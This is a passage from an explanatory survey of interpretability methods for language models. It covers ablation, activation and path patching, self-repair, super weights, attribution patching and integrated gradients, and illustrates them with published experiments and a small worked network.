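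Some neurons in real language models do almost exactly this. Researchers noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but almost no direct influence on which token comes next. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably did something useful. One group later named them entropy neurons, because raising their activations changed the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

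In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these neurons work through normalisation. They took six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, and replaced each one's activation with its average while the model processed 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in the model's prediction error, first letting the LayerNorm divisor adjust as usual and then holding it at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons, leaving only a small fraction in some cases.

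Stolfo and colleagues also found that the six neurons write almost entirely in about a dozen directions of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream. The unembedding matrix multiplies these directions by almost zero, so the neurons make the stream longer without favouring any token. The researchers found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B. That model uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism does not depend on LayerNorm's subtraction of the average.

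When text repeats itself, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident about what comes next, and some of its entropy neurons become more active. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 random passages, each repeated once. During the repeat, they capped individual entropy neurons at their average activation from the first copy. For one neuron, this reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70 per cent, which shows that the neuron had been holding the model's confidence down. On ordinary text, the same neuron made the model's correct predictions slightly worse but its confident errors less severe. The neuron's activation depended on attention heads several layers earlier that detect repetition. When the researchers made three of those heads attend only to the first token, the activation fell almost to its level before the repeat.

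Multiplying such a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, a common shortcut for estimating a neuron's effect on the logits, would suggest that it hardly matters. Any method that holds the divisor fixed has the same problem, including several in later sections that do so to make the arithmetic linear. Judging by the 100 random neurons, the error should be small for most neurons in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues studied only that layer, where no later attention or MLP layer can alter the effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shared divisor matters earlier in a model.

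### Flat zones and sudden changes

In experiments, small changes inside a language model usually have very little effect on its output, even though the model contains many gates, products and shared divisors. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated the last token's residual stream vector near the start of GPT-2 Small towards random directions, keeping its length the same. The output probabilities hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector instead of one the model had produced from text, they found no such stable range.

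In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer for pairs of prompts. They then replaced it with 50 blends running from one prompt's vector to the other's. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". For this pair and two other dissimilar pairs, the output stayed close to its starting point, jumped partway through and then levelled off near the other prompt's output. For three pairs of similar prompts, it changed at a fairly even rate.

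The researchers then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts through OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. So models learn the flat zones during training rather than getting them directly from the architecture.

These zones are much larger than linear regions. During a typical blend in the smallest Qwen2 model, the output jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign. Most of those changes must have had little effect or cancelled out. So the number of linear-region boundaries between two points is a poor guide to how much their outputs differ.

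Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, looked for the source of the flat zones in GPT-2 Large. The zones became flatter and the jump steeper with each layer the signal passed through. Freezing the MLP outputs at their average over the whole blend removed the zones. Freezing the attention outputs had little effect, even though softmax can produce flat stretches of its own. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves, although it was originally trained with LayerNorm. The slopes through the MLP layers were largest at the jump, where neurons also switched on and off more often. These results suggest that the MLP layers produce the flat zones, at least in GPT-2 Large and for the prompt pairs shown.

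It is less clear why models learn flat zones. One theory is that a model that keeps computing with overlapping features, known as superposition, has to suppress the interference between them without losing real signals. If so, it should ignore small changes in most directions but respond more readily to changes along the direction of a real feature. Heimersheim and Mendel reported early signs of this, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in that result because the choice of baseline may explain much of the difference.

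In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran a more careful test on six models. They estimated feature directions by averaging the difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then measured how far they had to rotate the stream along two of these directions, and along mixtures of the two, before the output changed sharply. They summarised the results with an exponent, p. If p is 2, a mixture needs no more rotation than either pure direction, and if p is higher, it needs more. In Gemma 2 9B, p averaged 2.42 for the estimated feature directions and close to 2 for random directions. The strictest control, which used directions from averaged differences between unrelated prompts, gave 2.05. The result for feature directions held in the other five models.

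The difference is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.42, one can go only about 6 per cent further along an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions than along either one alone. Errors in identifying the feature directions would lower the measured exponent, so the true figure may be higher. The result doesn't establish the theory, because, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out, the flat zones could also come from a general robustness to noise or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

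A 40-degree rotation moves a vector by about two-thirds of its length, which is probably much more than one neuron usually adds to the stream. Changing one neuron's activation would therefore often leave the model in the same flat zone, with little change in the output. The slope measured there would also be small, so it couldn't be used to predict the jump that a larger change, or several small ones in the same direction, could cause.

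The flat zones also seem to depend on the activations being realistic. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by combining features that a separately trained network had extracted from the model. These did not have flat zones like those around real activations. Replacing an activation with a value the model would never produce could therefore alter how the model responds to every further change.

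## Changing an activation and running the network again

To measure a removal effect, a researcher runs the network twice on the same input, once normally and once overwriting an activation as soon as the network has computed it. Researchers call this procedure ablation when the aim is to remove the information the activation carries. They can also ablate a whole attention head or layer by overwriting all its outputs at once, and most published experiments work at this coarser scale.

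The simplest replacement value is zero, but zero is arbitrary, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild*. If an activation is always close to 5, later neurons may rely on that 5 as a constant, much like a bias. Setting the activation to zero removes the constant along with the information. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs, which keeps the constant and removes only what varies between inputs.

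The result depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". One name occurs twice in every sentence of this kind, so an average over them would still contain that information. The researchers instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, using the same template each time to preserve the grammar.

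A third option, resample ablation, replaces the activation with its value on another input chosen at random. The network does produce such values, but a single value may happen to help or hurt, so researchers average the results over several inputs.

### Activation patching and causal tracing

In activation patching, the replacement value comes from running the network on a second input that differs from the first in one chosen respect. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on both, saving the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, and then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved value. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later layers use it. Repeating this for every layer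 and token position maps where the information is.

Activation patching finds only the parts of a model that respond differently to the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in the prompt. This reveals the parts that distinguish between the two, but not any part that responds the same way to all political leaders.

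The result also depends on which run receives the patch. Noising puts values from the altered prompt into the original run to show what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts original values into the altered run to show what restores it. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, noising one head at a time changes nothing and so misses both, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, as the earlier example max(0, u + v − 1) needs both u and v, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

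In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a form of denoising called causal tracing to study where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They first ran the model normally and saved its internal states. Then they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and ran the model again, which made it much less likely to answer "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved vector at one token and one layer.

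Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers then restored the stream in an early layer but kept that token's later MLP outputs at their noisy values. The restoration lost its effect, so the signal must have travelled through those MLP layers.

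Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and they built a method that inserts a new fact by editing the weights of one such layer. The edits worked, but their success is poor evidence for the tracing results, because finding the activations that restore an answer is apparently a different problem from finding the weights that will change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined edits at many layers and found that, once the choice of layer was taken into account, tracing effects explained at most an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation in success.

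Meng and colleagues reported similar results under several noise settings, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes adding noise as highly sensitive to the noise level and recommends pairs of real prompts instead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two approaches using 145 pairs of factual prompts matched in length. A real second prompt also supplies a specific wrong answer, so researchers can measure the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

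### Changing the signal along one route

Ablating an activation changes the signal on all its routes at once, which can hide large effects. In the small network with a = 2 and b = 1, replacing a with 0 leaves y at 2. The table shows what happens when only some of the neurons that take a as input receive the new value.

| Neurons that receive a = 0 | p | q | r | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
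| p only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q only | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| p and q | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Changing what p receives lowers y by 2, and changing what q receives raises it by 2. The removal effect of a is zero because these two effects cancel, not because a is unused.

The effects of separate routes do not always add up to their combined effect. If the replacement value is 3 instead of 0, changing only what p receives raises y by 2, and changing only what q receives raises it by 3. Changing both raises it by 9 rather than 5. The extra 4 comes from s, whose sum reaches 0 with the first change, 1 with the second and 2 with both.

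Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment for language models and called it path patching. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes. This method duplicates every shared part of the network until each route starts from its own copy of the input. In the small network, p and q each feed both r and s, so the method makes four copies of a, one for each route to y. A researcher can then change some copies and leave the others alone.

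Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output of GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they replaced its output with the one it produced on a sentence with random names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. They measured the gap between the logits for the two names, which averaged 3.56 in favour of the right one. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Three of them, the "name movers", attended to "Mary" and copied it to the output. Two others reduced the gap.

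The researchers then investigated why the name movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John". They patched only the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four heads that steered attention away from the repeated name. They then traced further back and found heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven groups.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used their version to test the standard explanation of why language models tend to predict "athan" after the token "N" when "Nathan" appeared earlier in the passage. In this explanation, one head labels each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" finds a token labelled "N" and copies it. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, the researchers kept the original signal on the routes that the explanation requires and replaced the other signals entering the induction heads with values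 from random text. They scored the result from 0 per cent, equivalent to replacing everything that passes through the induction heads, to 100 per cent, where the prediction error matched the original model's on every example.

The standard account scored 28.2 per cent. The score rose to 48.6 per cent when the researchers also let other first-layer heads pass on the particular tokens involved, and the results suggested that even earlier tokens mattered too. The simple account left out a surprising amount, given that the model was small and induction heads are among the best-understood parts of language models. The scoring was strict, though, because it counted errors on every example separately. Comparing average errors would have let improvements on some examples cancel damage on others.

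### Direct effects and self-repair

An attention head can affect a logit directly, by adding to the residual stream that the unembedding matrix converts into logits, or indirectly, by changing what later layers do. To calculate the direct effect of an ablation, researchers divide the change in the head's output by the original normalisation divisor and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which amounts to holding every later layer fixed. Only parts of the model working at the last token can affect the next-token logits directly, because a signal from an earlier token has to pass through an attention head to reach the last one. The total effect, or removal effect, also includes the changes in later layers.

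*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect of ablating a layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model was smaller than the layer's direct effect, for most layers and on most prompts. The total effect might be expected to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information. The paper describes two ways this could happen. Suppose a layer adds 3 to the logit for the right answer. In erasure, a later layer subtracts whatever the first one added, so the logit gains nothing whether or not the first layer works. In self-repair, the later layer does nothing while the first one works but adds 3 when it fails. In both cases, the first layer has a direct effect of 3, but ablating it has a total effect of zero.

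Wang and colleagues had already found self-repair in GPT-2 Small. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers and the other four had done different things. The researchers suspected that dropout had caused the self-repair, since this training method randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

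Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of the later layers changed. When they ablated an attention layer, another one often contributed more, and some late MLP layers that normally lowered the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these responses made up for about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The responses were also quite regular, and at layer 23 of 32, the direct effect that an ablation removed explained 92 per cent of the variation in the response.

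Single heads on ordinary text behave less predictably. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Experiments that ablated heads in several models, using up to a million tokens of varied text, showed self-repair in many of the later layers. The self-repair was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

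Some of this repair comes from normalisation rather than from backup. The output of a head with a large direct effect usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The normalisation divisor then shrinks, which enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15 and the ablation removes 0.5. If the smaller divisor enlarges the remaining 14.5 by 2 per cent, the logit is 14.79, a loss of only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

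Individual neurons account for another part of the repair. A neuron that normally counteracts a head has less to counteract once the head is gone. In Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron in the last MLP layer offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so researchers can't identify the repairing neurons once and freeze them for every prompt.

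Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers counteract each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions). When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove some of the correction, making the layer look less important than its output suggests. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't account for all self-repair.

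It is still unclear why models repair damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the earliest one does it and produces a signal that it is done. Under this hypothesis, if that head is missing, the signal is absent and a later head does the job. In support of this, they found that the backup name movers start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, induction heads do not seem to have backups, and some apparent repair may be a side effect of putting the model in a state it was never trained to handle.

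### Testing a whole circuit

Self-repair also makes it harder to check whether a circuit is a good explanation. A circuit may reproduce a behaviour on its own and still leave out parts that would do the same job. Researchers therefore ablate everything outside the circuit in one test and the circuit itself in another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, turn the results into two scores:

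faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average of a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between two logits. M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, "rest" is the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with both ablated. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation for their main results. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the logit gap is 5 in the whole model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with everything outside the circuit ablated and 2.2 with only the circuit ablated, the faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the completeness is 1.2/4 = 0.3. The circuit alone reproduces most of the behaviour, but the rest of the model alone still produces nearly a third of it.

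Wang and colleagues used earlier versions of these tests. Their 26-head circuit produced 87 per cent of the full model's logit gap. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came at least as close, so this score alone couldn't show that anything was missing. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The two behaved alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole group. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the two logit gaps differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original gap of 3.56. Faithfulness scores can also change considerably with the details of the ablation.

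### The super weight: a trace from one weight

Changing a single number in Llama 7B can break the whole model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They could trace the signal most of the way from one weight to the output because the signal is so large.

The signal starts in an early MLP layer, layer 2 counting from zero. Neuron 7,003 has an unusually large activation there, and an unusually large weight connects it to entry 3,968 of the residual stream. The product of the activation and the weight is very large and accounts for nearly all of that entry's value. Yu and colleagues call the weight a super weight and the resulting value a super activation. The super activation appears at the same place whatever the prompt, and the residual stream carries it through the remaining layers at the same size.

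To test whether the weight causes the super activation, the researchers set the weight to zero. The super activation shrank by 75 per cent, and the model started producing gibberish. They then kept the weight at zero but restored the super activation to its original value in the layer where it first appears, which is denoising with a damaged model instead of a damaged prompt.

| Version of Llama 7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
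|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other very large weights deleted | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| Super weight deleted, super activation restored | 50.09% | 720.57 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 6 is like choosing among six equally likely tokens, so the damaged model was almost useless at predicting text. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Over 500 prompts, deleting the weight made "the" about twice as likely and a comma about ten times as likely.

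Restoring the super activation recovered about 43 per cent of the lost accuracy, so more than half of the damage must have reached the output some other way. One likely reason is that the weight acts at every token, so deleting it also changes many smaller activations that the researchers did not restore.

Even 43 per cent may be too high. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the restored model's published scores match the original's to two decimal places. That is odd for a model with a perplexity above 700 and could be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery was about 31 per cent.

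The collapse is well established. For *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and all five broke down. In OLMo-1B, deleting two weights raised the perplexity from 13 to nearly 48,000. In five other models, they deleted the largest weights in the same type of matrix and saw no effect. They take this as evidence that not all models have super weights, but it may only show that size is a poor way to find them. Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for spikes in activations, and the super weight in Llama 7B is not the model's largest weight.

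Wesel (2025), who did look for activation spikes, provides better evidence that some models lack super weights. *Language models are getting harder to kill* covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many separate MLP blocks. Deleting the suspected super weights made Qwen3-MoE incoherent, but the other models Wesel tested kept producing sensible text.

### Unrealistic states and the number of runs

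An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Path patching often does this by design. In the small network with b = 1, no value of a gives p = 0 and q = 1 together, but changing only what p receives produces that state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often push a model's internal states away from those that occur naturally. They also adapted a training objective that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones.

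The type of ablation affects how often the normalisation divisor shrinks. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small model and checked the divisor on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. It shrank on 91 per cent of those tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. They advise against zero ablation for this reason and suggest holding the divisor fixed. But this also hides real effects, such as those of the entropy neurons in GPT-2, which work by changing the divisor.

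Self-repair also makes it hard to say what a head's "true" effect would be if the model fully compensated for its loss. The total effect correctly predicts the result of removing the head, while the direct effect describes what the head adds in normal operation. Rushing and Nanda argue that this problem matters less for finding circuits, because a few heads are so much more important than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. It matters more for heads near the cut-off and for measuring the size of an effect.

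Finally, each change needs its own run. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so ablating each one separately at each token of a ten-token prompt takes about 4.6 million runs. At 100 runs per second, that is almost 13 hours for one prompt and one replacement value. Testing the neurons in pairs, to catch backups that only matter when another neuron is ablated, would take about 10 trillion runs. Gradients can be used to estimate the effects of all the single changes from a few passes through the network, but less accurately.

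## Estimating effects with gradients

A backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation in a network at once. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule from calculus layer by layer. The earlier calculation that worked backward through the small network without ReLUs was a backward pass. With the ReLUs restored, a signal also has to stop at any neuron whose gate is closed. The slope for an activation h is

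slope for h = Σ_j (slope for j) × (gate of j) × (weight from h to j)

where the sum runs over the neurons j that take h as input. A ReLU's gate is 1 or 0. For a smooth activation function, the gate is the steepness of the curve at that neuron's sum. With a = 2 and b = 1, the only closed gate is the one at s:

| Activation | Calculation | Slope of y |
|---|---|---|
| r | weight to y | 1 |
| s | weight to y | 4 |
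| p | 1 × 1 × 2 + 4 × 0 × 1 | 2 |
| q | 1 × 1 × 1 + 4 × 0 × (−2) | 1 |
| a | 2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1) | 1 |
| b | 2 × 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 × 3 | 1 |

Nudging each activation and rerunning the network would take six extra runs. The backward pass uses the slopes of later neurons to compute those of earlier ones, so it takes the same amount of compute however many activations a researcher wants to examine. A forward and a backward pass together take a small constant multiple of the compute of a forward pass alone, according to *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026). Each backward pass computes slopes for only one output number, such as the gap between two logits.

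### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses these slopes to estimate what activation patching would measure:

estimated change in output = slope × (replacement value − original value)

For an attention head, which outputs many numbers, a researcher does this for each number and adds up the results. Neel Nanda described the method in a 2023 post, *Attribution patching: Activation patching at industrial scale*. In Llama 3.1 8B, one forward pass on each of two prompts and one backward pass give an estimate for every neuron at every token. Testing each neuron separately at every token of a ten-token prompt would take 4.6 million runs.

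*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to the connections between parts of a model (edge attribution patching, or EAP). Using the estimates to find circuits worked better than an earlier automated search, but the estimates correlated fairly weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. For the connection with the most extreme estimate, the researchers moved the signal gradually towards its replacement value. The output changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

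Attribution patching also gives the wrong estimate in the small network. When a changes from 2 to 0, the estimate is 1 × (0 − 2) = −2, but the removal effect is zero because the slope changes sign between those values.

### Missed effects

A researcher can easily catch overestimates by running the network to check the largest estimates. Activations that matter but have estimates near zero are harder to catch. *AtP* (2024), by János Kramár and colleagues, identifies two causes of these near-zero estimates.

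The first is saturation. Suppose an attention head gives three positions scores of 2, 1 and 10, so the third position receives 99.95 per cent of the attention. Softmax is almost flat at that point. If replacing an activation lowers the third score from 10 to 0, the slope predicts that the position will lose about half a percentage point of attention, but it actually loses 91. The paper's fix is to recompute softmax exactly when patching a query or key, and use slopes only for the layers after it.

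The second is cancellation between routes. If the weight from p to r in the small network were 1 instead of 2, the two open routes from a would have products of 1 and −1. The slope for a would then be zero, so the estimate would be zero for any replacement value, yet replacing a = 2 with 0 would raise y from 1 to 2. Kramár and colleagues deal with this by leaving out parts of the network during the backward pass, a form of dropout, so the positive and negative effects don't always cancel.

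Both remedies can still miss some large effects, so the paper adds a check. After setting aside the activations with large estimates, a researcher patches random groups of the remaining ones. If these groups have little effect, the researcher can put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with measured effects on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error ranged from 7 per cent of the range of true effects, for Gemma 2 2B on a task about comparing numbers, to 69 per cent, for Pythia 410M on factual recall. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching, because the estimate was 4.4 times too small.

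The main part of the error comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. For a single activation it is

error ≈ ½ × curvature × (change in activation)²

Some earlier corrections used only the curvature at the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the output, which includes the effects of everything downstream, was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature made them far worse than not correcting them.

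Adding the full curvature term reduced the error for Llama 3.1 8B from 20 to 8 per cent when the task was to complete sentences with the right name. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced it to 4 per cent. On factual recall, the same five steps reduced the error only from 53 to 49 per cent. In Pythia 410M, the single-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error on the name task. Correcting for curvature wouldn't help in the small network either, because a ReLU network's curvature is zero except at the points where a gate opens or closes.

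The correction also takes more computation than patching the head directly. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the correction, whereas patching takes one forward run and gives the exact effect. The curvature analysis is therefore more useful for explaining the errors than for removing them.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, later used exact measurements of some neurons to correct the estimates for the rest. They noticed that on a single prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. They measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each tested layer of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the 256 were a sample spread evenly from the smallest estimates to the largest, and the rest were the neurons with the largest estimates. They then shifted every unmeasured neuron's estimate by the median error in the even sample. This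 reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. Shifting by the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings, because those neurons' errors were not typical.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent. But on the name task in Qwen 2.5 7B, they increased the error by 52 per cent, so a correction needs checking on each new task.

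### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced in 2017, averages the slope over a range of values instead of relying on one point. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline x′ to their actual values x. The score for input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the way along the line. In practice, researchers average the slope at a limited number of points, with one backward pass for each.

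If a moves from 0 to 2 while b stays at 1, the slope is −1 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second half. The average slope is 0, which matches the removal effect. This match always holds when a single number moves, because adding up the slopes along a line gives the total change between its ends.

When several inputs move together, the scores still add up to the total change but may not match the removal effects. Moving from a = 0 and b = 0 to a = 2 and b = 1 raises y from 0 to 2. Both slopes are 0 for the first third of the way, while the gate of r is closed, and 1 after that, so the average slope is 2/3 for each input. Integrated gradients therefore assigns 4/3 to a and 2/3 to b. The removal effects are 0 for a and −9 for b, since setting b alone to zero raises y to 11. The scores are contributions in the sense defined earlier, and they depend on the baseline and on the line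 from it to the input.

Researchers have adapted the method to hidden activations in several ways, which Arora and colleagues compare in an appendix to their work on neuron circuits. Conductance, which they consider the most principled, still moves the inputs step by step. At each step, it multiplies the output's slope with respect to the hidden activation by the change in that activation, and the score is the sum of these products. As a moves from 0 to 2 with b = 1, p rises by 1 with a slope of 2, so its score is 2, and q falls by 2 with a slope of 1, so its score is −2. These scores are consistent with the opposing effects found with path patching.

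A common variant, IG-inputs, averages the slopes first and then multiplies by the activation's total change. This can give a different result from conductance if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the line, where the output's slope with respect to it is 0, and stays at 1 in the second half, where that slope is 4. Conductance gives 0 and IG-inputs gives 2. Another variant, IG-activations, keeps the prompt fixed and varies the hidden activation directly.

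With ten points, IG-inputs scores every activation in ten backward passes. Moving each hidden activation separately takes far more passes. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so using ten points for each would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days for one task. Patching the heads directly takes 1,024 forward runs and gives the exact values that these averages approximate. Moving many activations together takes fewer passes, but the scores are then no longer guaranteed to match the removal effects.

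### Shattered gradients

An average over ten points is reliable only if the slope changes fairly smoothly between them. In 2017, David Balduzzi and colleagues showed that it doesn't in deep networks without skip connections, a problem they called shattered gradients. As these networks get deeper, the slopes at similar inputs resemble each other less, until the slope varies almost like random noise from one input to the next. A slope measured at one input is then a poor guide to the effect of even a small change, and integrated gradients needs many more points to give a stable average.

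Skip connections reduce the problem by providing short routes with few gates. Transformers have such routes through the residual stream, but their gradients are still not perfectly steady. Arora and colleagues cite earlier evidence that integrated gradients is noisy on deep models and takes a lot of compute to calculate accurately.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which gives researchers a common way to compare these methods. One of its two tracks tests how well a method finds circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up and reports results on a private test set. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are completing sentences with the right name, two-digit arithmetic,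 simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions (ARC, in easy and challenge sets). The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75 per cent of the answers right.

Each method ranks a model's components or connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, in nine sizes from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model, and patches everything else with values from a prompt that has a different answer. It then calculates the faithfulness of each circuit and combines the results into two scores:

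- CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- CMD is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

The two scores can favour different methods. Here are the private-test results for three methods that rank connections:

| Method | Names, Qwen 2.5: CPR | Names, Qwen 2.5: CMD | ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1: CPR | ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1: CMD |
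|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (one slope) | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| EAP with IG-inputs | 1.63 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| EAP with IG-activations | 1.63 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

IG-inputs had a better CPR than plain EAP in all 11 reported results. On CMD, it was better in four, worse in three and equal in four. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a clearer advantage for integrated gradients in small circuits. With 5 per cent of connections, EAP with integrated gradients had a median faithfulness of 0.90 and never fell below 0.3 on the data used to find the circuit, while plain EAP fell below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases.

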